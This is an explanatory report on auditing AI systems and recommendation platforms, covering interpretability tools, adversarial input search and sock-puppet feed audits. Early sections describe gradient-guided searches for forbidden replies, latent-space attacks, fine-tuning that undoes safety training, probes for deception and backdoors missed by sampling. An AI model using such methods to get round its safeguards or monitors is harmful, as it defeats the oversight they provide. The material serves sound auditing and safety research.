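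A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but a failed one can also be useful. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no probe could predict from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than a set of sample conversations. The auditor would first have to rule out that the probes failed because they were too simple or had too little training data.

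The typical error in looking inside a model is to assume that it uses any information a probe can find there. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, every sentence was in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. They did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word representations the models started with. When the models started with random ones instead, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63 per cent.

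An auditor who can read users' race from a recommender system's internal representations has not shown that race affects the ranking. Similarly, a lie detector can go wrong if it has learned to recognise an instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. Goyal and colleagues suggest this is one reason their probes did much worse on new types of lie.

**Sparse autoencoders.** A probe can look only for a property that the auditor has thought of. A sparse autoencoder gives the auditor a list of candidates. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the model under audit. It turns each list of activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

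f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)  
ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activations, and the second penalises using many features. For example, the network could rebuild the activations (3, 3) from 3 units of a feature along (1, 0) and 3 units of another along (0, 1), a total of 6. If it also has a feature halfway between them, along (0.71, 0.71), it needs only about 4.2 units of that one, so the second term favours the single feature.

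An auditor, or another language model, then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives the feature a label. Researchers have applied this method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The method can support the claim that a particular pattern was active on a particular input, but the label is an interpretation and may be wrong. A feature labelled "deception" might respond to any story about liars, including a summary of a crime novel, and stay at zero when the model misleads a user. The auditor can check the label against new texts, including some that should not activate the feature. The autoencoder also reconstructs the model's activity imperfectly, so the pattern that matters may be in the part it leaves out.

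**Steering.** To find out whether a pattern affects the model's replies, an auditor can change the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction and α sets the strength of the change. A common way to choose v is to subtract the average activations for one kind of reply from those for another. In the lie-detector example, the averages are (4.5, 2.5) for lies and (1.5, 2.5) for honest replies, so v = (3, 0). With α = 1, steering moves the first honest reply from (1, 2) to (4, 2), where one of the lies was. If the model then starts giving false answers, and random vectors of the same length do not have this effect, the auditor has evidence that the direction influences lying. Auditors can also run the opposite test, which Tlaie and Farrell call concept erasure, by removing a concept such as gender from the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes.

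Steering can also create behaviour that the model would never show by itself. With α = 10, the same honest reply moves to (31, 2), far from any of the activations in the example. Bad behaviour in that state may result more from the intervention than from the model. Even weak steering shows only what the model does in a certain state, and the auditor still has to find out whether any real input would produce that state.

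Gradient-guided search helps an auditor find inputs on which the model fails. The auditor chooses a measure of failure, such as the probability of a forbidden reply, and calculates its gradient, which shows how the measure would change with small changes to the input. The search then changes the input in the direction that most increases this measure, and repeats. This is straightforward for images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter. Words can't change by small amounts, so a search over text uses gradients to shortlist replacements and then tests them. A prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about a million single replacements, far too many to test at each step. One gradient calculation can rank them roughly, so the auditor tests only the best few hundred.

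A failure found in this way is firm evidence, since anyone with access to the same model can enter the input and see it fail. Casper and colleagues note that such searches often produce strings that look like nonsense to people, which human testers would be very unlikely to find. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence, because it may have stalled or used a poor measure of failure. A nonsense string is also better evidence of how the model responds to deliberate attacks than of how it behaves in ordinary use.

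Auditors can search directly for activations that cause harmful behaviour, which is easier than searching for words that do. Casper and colleagues argue that withstanding these "latent space" attacks gives stronger assurance about a model. A failure is harder to interpret because, as with steering, there may be no input that produces those activations.

Safety training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing its ability to carry them out. An auditor can look for such an ability by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of new examples. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safeguards. Fine-tuning therefore helps auditors estimate what someone could do with stolen weights, or with a model that the company lets customers fine-tune.

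The main risk of error is that the extra training teaches the model the ability instead of revealing it. The auditor can reduce this risk by testing the model on tasks the new examples did not cover, and by giving the same examples to a model known to lack the ability. A badly configured run can also fail to reveal an ability the model has. Finding good settings may take weeks or months, which is one reason Casper and colleagues want auditors to have the developer's code as well as the model.

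### Trade secrets, stolen weights and cost

Charnock and colleagues describe the risks to a company of giving outsiders this kind of access. Even token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Activations and gradients reveal more, and in some cases might let an attacker reconstruct the weights. The evaluators' findings are sensitive too, because a list of weak points in a company's safety filters would help people who want to get past them. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

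Casper and colleagues think that companies can reduce the risk from auditors to about that from their own employees. Employees may even be the greater risk, since developers regularly recruit researchers from their rivals. Companies also have less defensible reasons to refuse access, because a deep audit may expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its planned AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

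One way to protect the weights is to have auditors work in a secure room at the company. Other industries already accept such arrangements. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation, but think it is not yet feasible across national borders. AI has no comparable international agency, and governments may fear that foreign inspectors are spies.

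Auditors can also work remotely, by sending their code to the company's machines and receiving only the results. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 pilot of this approach at the French video platform Dailymotion, with software from the nonprofit OpenMined. Dailymotion stored data about its videos, including how strongly its algorithm recommended each one, on a secure server, and gave outside researchers mock data to write their analysis code with. The company then reviewed the code and ran it on the real data. Without seeing the real data, the researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. However, the pilot covered only records of what the system had recommended, not the model's internal representations.

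OpenMined later ran a more ambitious trial with the developer Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. It placed a model and a set of biology questions in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that can prove which code it has run. Anthropic could not see the questions, and the institute could not see the weights. After setup, the evaluation took under two hours. But the trial used public substitutes for private material, with GPT-2, a model from 2019, answering questions from an open dataset. The code only asked the model questions, so the trial did not test whether an enclave could support a search with gradients or a full interpretability study. In early 2025, Tlaie and Farrell still considered it unknown whether such enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters.

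Even with remote access, the results an auditor receives can leak information. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who asks for the products of weights and activations, which might make it possible to reconstruct the weights. They suggest letting the developer object to a request and having someone else rule on the dispute.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne object in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that most proposals, including Casper and colleagues', protect the developer's secrets but not the auditor's. If the whole audit runs on the developer's servers, the developer may see the test questions and could train the next model on them. The enclave trial kept the questions secret, although Anthropic could still read the code that submitted them to the model.

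The demand on staff time is harder to reduce through engineering. Company staff have to set up the safeguards, supervise the auditors and answer their questions, and the people who can do this may be busy with a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison and using common standards, so that the company and its auditors do not have to renegotiate every detail. They also propose increasing access with the stakes: black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access for step changes or when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

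Companies do not have to use better technology when it becomes available. In the deployments that Beers and Toner describe, the company could refuse any question. Beers and Toner want legislation to back important research that a company would rather decline. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside access to frontier models still depended on the developers' discretion, and that grey-box and white-box access remained highly limited.

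## What a test-account audit can prove: design, sample size and real users

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers invent the users, so the result depends on their choices as well as on the platform. They give each account a history, a rule for how to behave and usually a matching account for comparison. They also decide where and on what device to run the accounts, how often to repeat the test, how to label the videos and what to measure. Any poor choice can produce a pattern that the platform did not cause or hide one that it did.

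### Design choices and the errors they cause

If researchers fill a test account's history with far more extreme content than anyone watches, the audit describes a feed that no real user would see. Hosseinmardi and colleagues criticise earlier work for this. Only about 1 per cent of the viewing histories they took from a panel of Americans consisted mainly of far-right news.

The last video an account watches can affect its recommendations more than everything it watched before. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, trained accounts on 32 videos, either fringe videos on subjects such as the flat earth or popular videos on the same subjects. Each account then opened a "seed" video, either obscure or popular, and followed YouTube's recommendations for ten steps. Changing the seed shifted the recommended videos'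 average view count by 1.5 or 2.9 million, depending on the account's history, while changing all 32 training videos shifted it by 0.8 or 1.8 million. These figures exclude the ordinary variation between identical accounts. The experiment used only two seeds, chosen to be as different as possible, so it probably exaggerates how much the seed matters in a typical audit.

An audit's result also depends on how far the account follows the recommendations. The first set of recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views per video, while the tenth averaged 6.0 million and came from a narrower range of channels. Two teams could disagree about whether YouTube promotes niche content just because they stopped at different points.

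The behaviour rule determines what the account does with each video. *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, from the Kempelen Institute (KInIT) in Slovakia, describes a re-run of audits from 2021 and 2022. In the original studies, following creators had the strongest effect on the feed, but in the re-run, watching videos for longer did. An audit that copied the old rule would now miss the strongest signal. KInIT's *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) points out that some videos last only 10 to 15 seconds, so software that spends a few seconds deciding whether to skip one has already shown interest in it.

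On YouTube, Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference between accounts that played videos to the end and accounts that played only part of them, or between accounts that were logged in and accounts that only kept YouTube's cookies in the browser. They concluded that auditors could save money by playing only part of each video and not logging in. But they had only four sets of recommendations on each side of these comparisons, too few to rule out sizeable effects. When they compared playing half of each video with playing a quarter, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on average views ran from −3.5 to +1.5 million. Hosseinmardi and colleagues, by contrast, found that logging in changed how closely YouTube's recommendations resembled what the account had watched.

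Choices like these may help explain why two audits of YouTube found opposite political leanings. Chandio and colleagues point out that the audits differed in how they maintained their accounts, how much of each video they played and which seeds they chose. In Chandio and colleagues' own experiments, changing the seed had a clear effect, and clearing an account's watch history changed its recommendations. Playing less of each video had no measurable effect, and neither did using cookies instead of logged-in accounts.

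A control account shows what the platform would have recommended anyway. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, gave one TikTok account an interest in cooking and another an interest in sports betting. The chosen topic made up 44.5 per cent of each account's feed. A control account that skipped everything got 8.5 per cent cooking videos and 1.5 per cent betting videos. TikTok had therefore increased the share of cooking videos about fivefold and of betting videos about thirtyfold, although the second figure is rough because the control account was shown only three betting videos.

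The best control is an account that differs from the test account in only one respect. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that auditors often change two things at once. If researchers give an account an older user's birth date and also make it behave as they think an older person would, they cannot separate the platform's response to age from its response to behaviour. Even identical accounts get different videos, because recommender systems include some randomness. An auditor therefore needs several identical accounts to measure how much the videos differ by chance.

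Differences in location or timing can look like personalisation. To limit this, Chandio and colleagues ran all their accounts from one place, connected them to servers in the same region and kept matching accounts synchronised to within seconds. The device may also affect what an audit finds. About two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, yet most earlier audits used the website. Kaplan and colleagues knew of no evidence on whether the mobile and website feeds behave alike.

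A single run may coincide with a news event or a platform's trial of a new feature, so auditors need to repeat it. This is hard on TikTok. KInIT had to keep repairing its software over a seven-month project, because a bot that looks for a button marked "Allow All" fails when TikTok changes the label to "Accept". Some of the teams whose audits KInIT was repeating had not published their code or fully described their methods. When a repeat gives a different result, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the first audit was wrong or the platform has changed. KInIT proposes continuous audits, which would at least show when the result changed. Until those exist, a regulator should treat each result as a measurement on a particular date.

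Labelling errors distort results most when the content is rare. KInIT used a language model to label videos for its audit of contested topics, and tested the model on 350 videos that people had labelled. The model got the topic right 95 to 98 per cent of the time, and all its topic errors were false positives. If only 20 videos in 1,000 are about vaccines, a model that wrongly labels 2 per cent of the unrelated videos as vaccine videos will add about 20 to the 20 it correctly finds. About half of its vaccine labels will then be wrong.

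Manual checks can catch such failures. In the audit of advertising to minors, two researchers checked 113 videos, and each agreed with the software about the type of advertisement in about nine out of ten. They had already dropped a fourth pair of accounts, which had an interest in politics. TikTok had filled those feeds with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which were hard for both the software and the human labellers to classify.

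The last choice is what to count. Some advertisements that match an account's interest would have appeared anyway, so the advertising audit subtracted the share of advertisements on the same topic that TikTok showed to accounts of the same age with other interests. Without this subtraction, a topic that is popular with advertisers could look like profiling.

### Testing audits on a simulated Twitter

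On a real platform, outsiders usually can't check an audit's conclusion against the actual ranking rule. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, avoided this problem by simulating a platform whose ranking rules they set. Volunteers donated records of 16.7 million tweets that Twitter showed them. The researchers used these records to train models that predict how likely a user is to like or retweet a tweet. They then simulated 15 days of timelines for 6,363 real French accounts, using posts from the accounts each one followed. Each simulated user got one timeline ranked by predicted engagement and another with the newest tweets first.

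The measured effect of ranking on tweet age depended heavily on how many accounts each test account followed. When test accounts followed 10 to 100 others, the median tweet was 2.8 hours old in the chronological timeline and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one. When they followed a realistic number, the figures were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. An auditor whose test accounts followed only 10 to 100 others would report that ranking makes the median tweet less than twice as old, when for typical users it makes it almost six times as old. Three quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, but the test accounts in one earlier audit followed fewer than 60.

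Session length changed the result too. When the simulated users read 10 tweets, the median tweet was 25 minutes old in the chronological timeline and about 4.5 hours old in the ranked one. When they read 50, the chronological median rose to 67 minutes, while the ranked median stayed at about 4.5 hours. The volunteers read a median of 30 tweets per session, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti published the full distribution so that other auditors can use it.

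They also examined a political question that Twitter's own researchers had studied. For a group of politicians, they defined amplification as

amplification = (views in ranked timelines ÷ views in chronological timelines) − 1

Across all users, ranking appeared to favour the right, and tweets from far-right members of the French parliament got 69.6 per cent more views in the ranked timelines. Among users with similar political leanings, however, ranking mostly favoured politicians they already agreed with. Far-left users, for example, saw 42 per cent more tweets from Communist members and 31 per cent fewer from the centrist governing party.

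A ranking rule that treats both sides alike can still increase one side's views more than the other's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 users lean right and 40 lean left, and that each sees 10 tweets from each side in the chronological timeline. Ranking raises the number from the user's own side to 15 and cuts the number from the other side to 8. Views of right-wing tweets rise from 1,000 to 60 × 15 + 40 × 8 = 1,220, or 22 per cent. Views of left-wing tweets rise from 1,000 to 40 × 15 + 60 × 8 = 1,080, or 8 per cent. The right gains more because more of the users lean right, so a regulator would be wrong to conclude that the rule favours right-wing content.

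In one exception to this pattern, far-left users also saw up to twice as many tweets from some far-right politicians as in the chronological timeline. This seems to be because both groups are hostile to elites, which a left-right scale does not capture.

The result also depended on how exposure was measured. Ranking cut the number of far-left users who saw at least one tweet from the left-wing party LFI by about 10 per cent, but it raised the total number of times far-left users saw such tweets by 34 per cent, because those who did see them saw them more often.

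The simulation does not reproduce Twitter's algorithm, which uses more signals and adds posts from accounts that the user does not follow. It shows that an audit of all users together can mislead, but not that any particular audit of Twitter did. Morosini and colleagues grouped test accounts by political leaning on the real platform, by then called X, shortly after the 2024 US election, and still found an advantage for the right. For left-leaning accounts, the share of right-leaning posts was 22 per cent higher in X's ranked feed than in its chronological feed, and for right-leaning accounts it was 25 per cent higher. Grouping users can help auditors find out which explanation holds.

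### How many accounts an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a platform shows more videos from party A to accounts in one city than in another. Accounts with identical settings will still get somewhat different feeds. Let σ be the standard deviation of party A's share among such accounts, and δ the difference between the cities that the auditor wants to detect. The number of accounts needed in each city is roughly

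n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/δ²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, which is its statistical power. If σ is 0.10, or 10 percentage points, the auditor needs about 63 accounts per city to detect a difference of 5 points and about 392 per city to detect a difference of 2 points.

Many audits are much smaller. With the same σ, four accounts per group can detect only differences of about 20 points or more, and the formula underestimates this threshold for groups that small. The September 2025 audit that found TikTok treated the American right and its opponents evenly had only four accounts on each side. If accounts vary as much as in this example, its result is compatible with equal treatment and with a gap of 10 points.

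Using twins reduces the number of accounts an audit needs, because a busy news day affects both accounts in a pair. If the results of twins have a correlation of r, the number of pairs needed is the figure above multiplied by (1 − r). With r = 0.5, the audit needs about 32 pairs instead of 63 accounts per group.

A large number of videos does not make up for a small number of accounts. Videos in the same feed resemble each other, since they all reflect that account's history and whatever the platform has inferred from it. If an audit collects N videos, with m from each account and a correlation of ρ between videos in the same account, they carry about as much information as

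N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent videos. The TikTok audit of the 2024 election recorded 284,093 recommendations to 323 accounts, or about 880 each. If ρ were 0.05, which is an assumption and not a measured value, these would count as only about 6,300 independent videos. (The 340,000 videos and 381 runs in the introduction to the preprint would count as about 7,500.) An analyst who treated every video as independent would get a margin of error almost seven times too small. Comparing whole accounts in pairs, as that audit did, helps to avoid this mistake.

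Under this formula, an account never counts for more than 1/ρ independent videos, however long it runs. In this example the limit is 20, and the first 100 videos count for about 17. An auditor who wants a more precise average should therefore open more accounts, and run them for longer only to study how the feed changes over time.

### Rare failures

An auditor who sees no failures in n independent trials can rule out only failure rates above about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n.

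If a chatbot gives 3,000 replies without a failure, the result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000. At 10 million conversations a day, that could mean 10,000 failures daily. Lowering this upper bound to 1 in a million takes 3 million replies without a failure. The bound holds only for the kinds of prompt the auditor sampled, so it does not cover a backdoor whose trigger was missing from the sample. A gradient-guided search that finds nothing provides no such bound, because it does not sample prompts at random.

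In an audit of a feed, each account usually counts as one independent trial. Suppose that 20 accounts watch 500 videos each and none drifts into extremist content. The bound is 3/20, so up to 15 per cent of similar accounts could still drift. The auditor should not divide 3 by the 10,000 videos watched, because the audit is estimating how many users drift and only 20 simulated users took part.

### Test accounts compared with real users

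A larger sample cannot correct for test accounts that behave unlike people. Researchers have tried to address this by loading bots with real users' histories and by having real users follow a bot's rules.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues did the first. They had 15 months of browsing records from a panel of 87,988 Americans, and chose 125 YouTube histories, with many more heavy viewers of far-right content than a random sample would contain. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos. One of them, the control, then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three, which the paper calls "counterfactual bots", followed simple rules. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, another took a random sidebar suggestion and the third took a random video from the homepage. The researchers estimated the role of the user's preferences as

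preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

Under all three rules, the bots that relied on YouTube's recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. A smaller test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

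This is a good correction to audits that attribute extreme recommendations to the algorithm without estimating what the person would have watched otherwise. But "less partisan than the user's own choices" is a generous standard. If someone watches 60 per cent far-right videos and YouTube's suggestions are 20 per cent far-right, YouTube counts as a moderating influence, even if it shows almost no such videos to anyone else. The user's choices were not independent of YouTube either, since its earlier recommendations helped to form the history that the control bot replayed. An ordinary sock-puppet audit instead compares accounts with different histories. It can correctly find that YouTube recommends more far-right videos to people who already watch them, even when the counterfactual bots show that those people watch more than it recommends.

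When bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from YouTube's sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, whether the bots had previously watched 30 or 120 far-right videos. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still contained a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. These results fit the strong effect of the last video that Chandio and colleagues found, and suggest that an auditor who measures only the sidebar will underestimate how much history matters.

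The bots were still imperfect copies of real users. They compressed months of viewing into two or three days, watched each video for half as long as the real person had, and replayed only desktop viewing. The researchers also scored whole channels rather than individual videos.

The study in Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* took the second approach. In autumn 2020, researchers recruited 527 YouTube users, who installed a browser extension that recorded their recommendations. Each user started from one of 25 videos and had to click the recommendation in the same position, such as third, for 20 steps. The recommendations therefore reflected real users' histories, but not their choices of what to click during the test.

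Conservatives and liberals got slightly different recommendations that overlapped heavily. YouTube also moved everyone a little to the right, and this shift was much larger than the gap between the two groups. The researchers could not tell whether it came from the algorithm or from the supply of videos. Audits with test accounts have the same problem. Most people did not end up with extreme content, but 14 of the 527, or about 3 per cent, entered what the researchers defined as a rabbit hole. Their recommendations became more extreme than 95 per cent of all those in the study and also covered a narrow range of views.

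With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.6 to 4.4 per cent. On a platform as large as YouTube, 3 per cent of users is a lot of people. An audit with 20 accounts would have a 58 per cent chance of missing a problem that affects 14 users in 527, even if its accounts perfectly copied real people.

Rules of this kind leave out everything people do besides following recommendations. Brookings cites a 2023 *Science Advances* study by Chen and colleagues, which found that YouTube users reached "anti-social" content mainly through subscriptions and other channel features. A new test account with no subscriptions cannot reach videos that way. Hosseinmardi and colleagues partly tested for this by having 17 of their most partisan bots subscribe to the three channels they visited most, and the results barely changed. This suggests that subscriptions do not greatly alter what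 the algorithm recommends, but people may still use them to find extreme videos directly.

Together, these studies suggest that test accounts are good for showing how a platform responds to a given history and behaviour. They are poor for estimating how many people see harmful content, because that depends on how common those histories and behaviours are. An auditor can combine data from real users on how common they are with data from test accounts on how the platform responds to them.

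### Cloned accounts and AI agents

Two methods from 2026 try to improve the test accounts. Kaplan and colleagues found a way to copy one account's viewing history in TikTok's mobile app to another account. They recorded the data that the app sent about which videos the first account had watched or skipped, then sent equivalent data from a new account. This made the two accounts unusually well matched before they began to behave differently.

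To check that the copying worked, the team cloned a cooking account four times and requested the next 200 videos for every account without reporting whether anyone watched them. The clones got far more cooking videos than three new accounts did, and did not differ significantly from the original. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one history and one topic. Samples of 200 videos are also too small to reveal modest differences. If about 30 per cent of the videos were about cooking, two accounts would have to differ by roughly 12 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the team's 99 per cent level.

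The team then used clones to test whether users can remove a topic from their feed. Two clones of a cooking account kept watching cooking videos, two began to skip them, and two marked them as "Not Interested". Cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for the first pair, 16 per cent for the second and 4.75 per cent for the third. The team treated the 400 videos from each pair as independent and found all three differences statistically significant.

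With only two accounts in each pair, the significance of the results depends on ρ, the correlation between videos shown to the same account. If ρ is 0.05, the 400 videos count as only about 37 independent ones. The z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) for skipping versus marking as "Not Interested" then falls from 5.2 to 1.6, below the 2.58 required at the 99 per cent level. For watching versus marking as "Not Interested", it falls from 9.6 to 2.9, which is still significant. Clones with the same history may vary less than ordinary accounts, and if ρ is only 0.01, all three differences remain significant.

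The repeated runs are better evidence than any one of these tests. The team compared skipping with using the "Not Interested" button in 15 separate runs, five each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button worked significantly better in 10 of them, and the other five showed no significant difference. Chance differences between accounts are unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. In the last stage, some accounts started watching the unwanted topic again. The topic returned in 11 of 15 runs after a period of skipping and in 5 after a period of using the button.

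Cloning gives accounts matching histories, but those histories are still artificial. These accounts had one interest each, never liked or shared anything, and did not replace the unwanted topic with a new one as a real person might. The method also copies only viewing in the main feed, not searches. Kaplan and colleagues therefore do not claim that real users would get the same results.

AI agents are meant to make test accounts behave more realistically. Morosini and colleagues wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, location, race, education and political outlook drawn from US population data. For every post in the feed, they gave the language model GPT-4o the persona and the post, and the model selected whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post. Unlike a list of hashtags, this lets an account respond to posts that its designers did not anticipate.

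The design also separates behaviour from identity. Each persona had one group of accounts with a matching profile and three in which the researchers changed the apparent age, gender or location. The agent's instructions stayed the same, so a difference between groups would show how X responds to the changed detail. The researchers planned 20 accounts for each of the 56 groups, or 1,120 in total, but account verification failures left 826, or about 15 per group. If σ is 0.10, groups of that size can detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more.

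Changing these details had little effect on average across all personas. Two of 18 estimates were significant at the 5 per cent level, and neither remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. When the team analysed each persona separately, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice the 13 or so expected by chance. Joint tests also indicated that the effects differed between personas, sometimes in opposite directions. An audit that reports only an average could therefore miss unequal treatment of particular groups. But standard errors tend to be too small when groups contain so few accounts, which could explain part of the excess. The team calls this part of the analysis exploratory, and it does not justify accusing X of discriminating against any one persona.

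The agents were also much more active than people. They responded to about 63 per cent of posts, mostly by opening the replies, whereas users of most platforms engage with fewer than 1 per cent of recommended posts. The two figures do not count exactly the same actions, but the agents' likes alone came to almost 6 per cent. The agents were this active partly because the researchers told them to respond to at least one post in five, so that X would have data to learn from.

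Morosini and colleagues reply that their agents need to behave consistently, and realistically enough for X to personalise their feeds, but need not imitate people faithfully. This is a good defence of the comparisons between groups, because a quirk of GPT-4o that affects every group equally will cancel out. It is a weaker defence of the audit's main findings about X, which compare the ranked feed with the chronological one. Left-leaning agents, for instance, got an 80 per cent higher share of toxic posts in the ranked feed, while right-leaning agents got no significant increase. If left-leaning agents often opened the replies to hostile posts that real left-leaning users might scroll past, X may have treated this as interest and sent them more.

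Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well GPT-4o imitates people on social media. Researchers could test this by giving agents the histories of real people, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did with their bots, and comparing each agent's next choices with the person's.

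## What inside access to recommendation platforms has shown

Morosini and colleagues measured how much more right-leaning material X's ranked feed contained than its chronological one, but could not tell which part of X's software caused the difference. Platforms hold four kinds of evidence that could help answer such questions: their code, their experiments on users, their models' internal representations, and their internal documents.

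### X's published code

X published much of its recommendation code in March 2023 and substantially updated it in July 2023 and September 2025. Its owner, Elon Musk, said the release would let outsiders determine "with reasonable accuracy" what X would probably show users. Bekavac and Mayer examined how far the 2025 version makes that possible.

The code has about 615,000 lines, so the researchers worked backwards from what users see. They first used X's public statements to list components that seemed to be active or new, including those that use Grok, X's own language model. Starting from the code that assembles the "For You" timeline, they traced each listed component back to the data and models it depends on, and set aside code that the timeline doesn't use. When the running code needed something X had not published, they called it a dead-end. They sorted the components into four tiers.

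| Tier | What an auditor can work out | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | How the component behaves | The formula that converts an account's reputation into a score from 0 to 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | What it does, but not how strongly | The factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow |
| III. Interface only | Which signals it returns, but not how it produces them | The service that attaches Grok's labels to posts |
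| IV. Opaque | Only that it exists | The table that lists "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

As an example, Bekavac and Mayer traced how X decides whether to show a reply from a user with a blue badge to someone who does not follow that user. The reply must first appear in one of about 35 sources of posts from unfollowed accounts. Unpublished settings decide which sources run and how many posts each contributes (tier II), and several sources rely on external indexes (tier III). The code (tier I) then requires the reply to be less than 48 hours old, not a duplicate, and new to the viewer.

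Next, the system attaches information from external services (tier III) to the reply, such as the author's badge, a score for how well the reply matches the viewer's interests and, if enabled, Grok's labels. A ranking model called Navi, also external, predicts the probability of each of 15 kinds of engagement, and the weighted sum of these predictions is the reply's score.

The release contains 30 such weights for X's ranking models, and all 30 default to 0.0. With those values, the sum is zero for every post, so the code as published cannot rank anything. The real values are in a configuration that X has not released. The code gives a permitted range for each weight, but for 22 of the 30 the range runs from −10,000 to 10,000, so an auditor cannot tell whether those kinds of engagement raise or lower a post's score.

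Two further factors reduce the reply's score, one because the viewer does not follow the author and one because the post is a reply. Each defaults to 0.75, so together they multiply the score by 0.5625. A score of 0.35 would fall to about 0.20, unless X uses other values in production. Four filters, if switched on, then remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the system inserts advertisements and other modules among the remaining posts, mostly at positions fixed in the code.

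An auditor can therefore learn the order of the steps and several of the rules, but not whether this reply would rank above another post. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 dead-ends across the components they examined:

- two ranking models, Navi and an alternative called Phoenix
- the production values of the ranking weights, and the switches that determine which components run
- the services that compute interest similarity, and the settings and data behind reputation scores
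- the process that produces Grok's labels, the definitions of those labels, and the identifiers of its topic categories
- the source of the evergreen table, and the process that fills a separate index of evergreen videos
- the source of the badges other than the blue one
- the whole product behind a video carousel in the timeline

X's 2025 update left in place older code that the timeline no longer uses. This code refers to 36 settings that the current release does not define, including the 17 engagement weights of the 2023 ranking model and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. If Bekavac and Mayer had not checked whether the timeline still used this code, they would have reported mechanisms that X no longer runs.

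X sells its blue badge by subscription, and the EU has fined the company partly over the badge's design. The March 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts by badge holders by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer contains those multipliers. Its ranking model still receives the author's badge status, but the release does not show whether the badge raises or lowers a post's score.

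Even when such a boost is in the code, its effect on users can be hard to find. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) analysed feeds that other researchers had collected from 806 US Twitter users in February 2023, a month before the first release. The data included each user's ranked and chronological feeds from the same moment. Accounts with the paid badge gained no more visibility from ranking than unverified ones. Twitter may have been using other values at the time, or other parts of the system may have offset the boost. An auditor who had only read the code would probably have predicted a large advantage.

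When the Grok part of the system is on, it attaches 13 labels and scores to each post, including ones for spam, "slop" and low quality. The release does not define these terms, so an auditor cannot check whether Grok applies them evenly to different speakers. A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. For example, Bekavac and Mayer cite files from Meta's AI agent Muse, which someone had posted online, in which a "safety blocklist" included the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

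One of Grok's labels records whether a post leans left, leans right or is neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is used only for metrics and does not affect recommendations. The released code is consistent with this, because no filter, scoring factor or model input uses the label. However, the system can log how many posts of each kind a user received, together with the user's ID. This logging is off by default, and the release does not show whether X has turned it on or what X does with the counts.

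No test account could have revealed this label, since it does not have to change anything in the feed. Nothing in the released code ranks posts by Grok's political label, which makes such ranking a less likely explanation for the skew that Morosini and colleagues found. The skew could still arise in the ranking model, the weights or the supply of posts.

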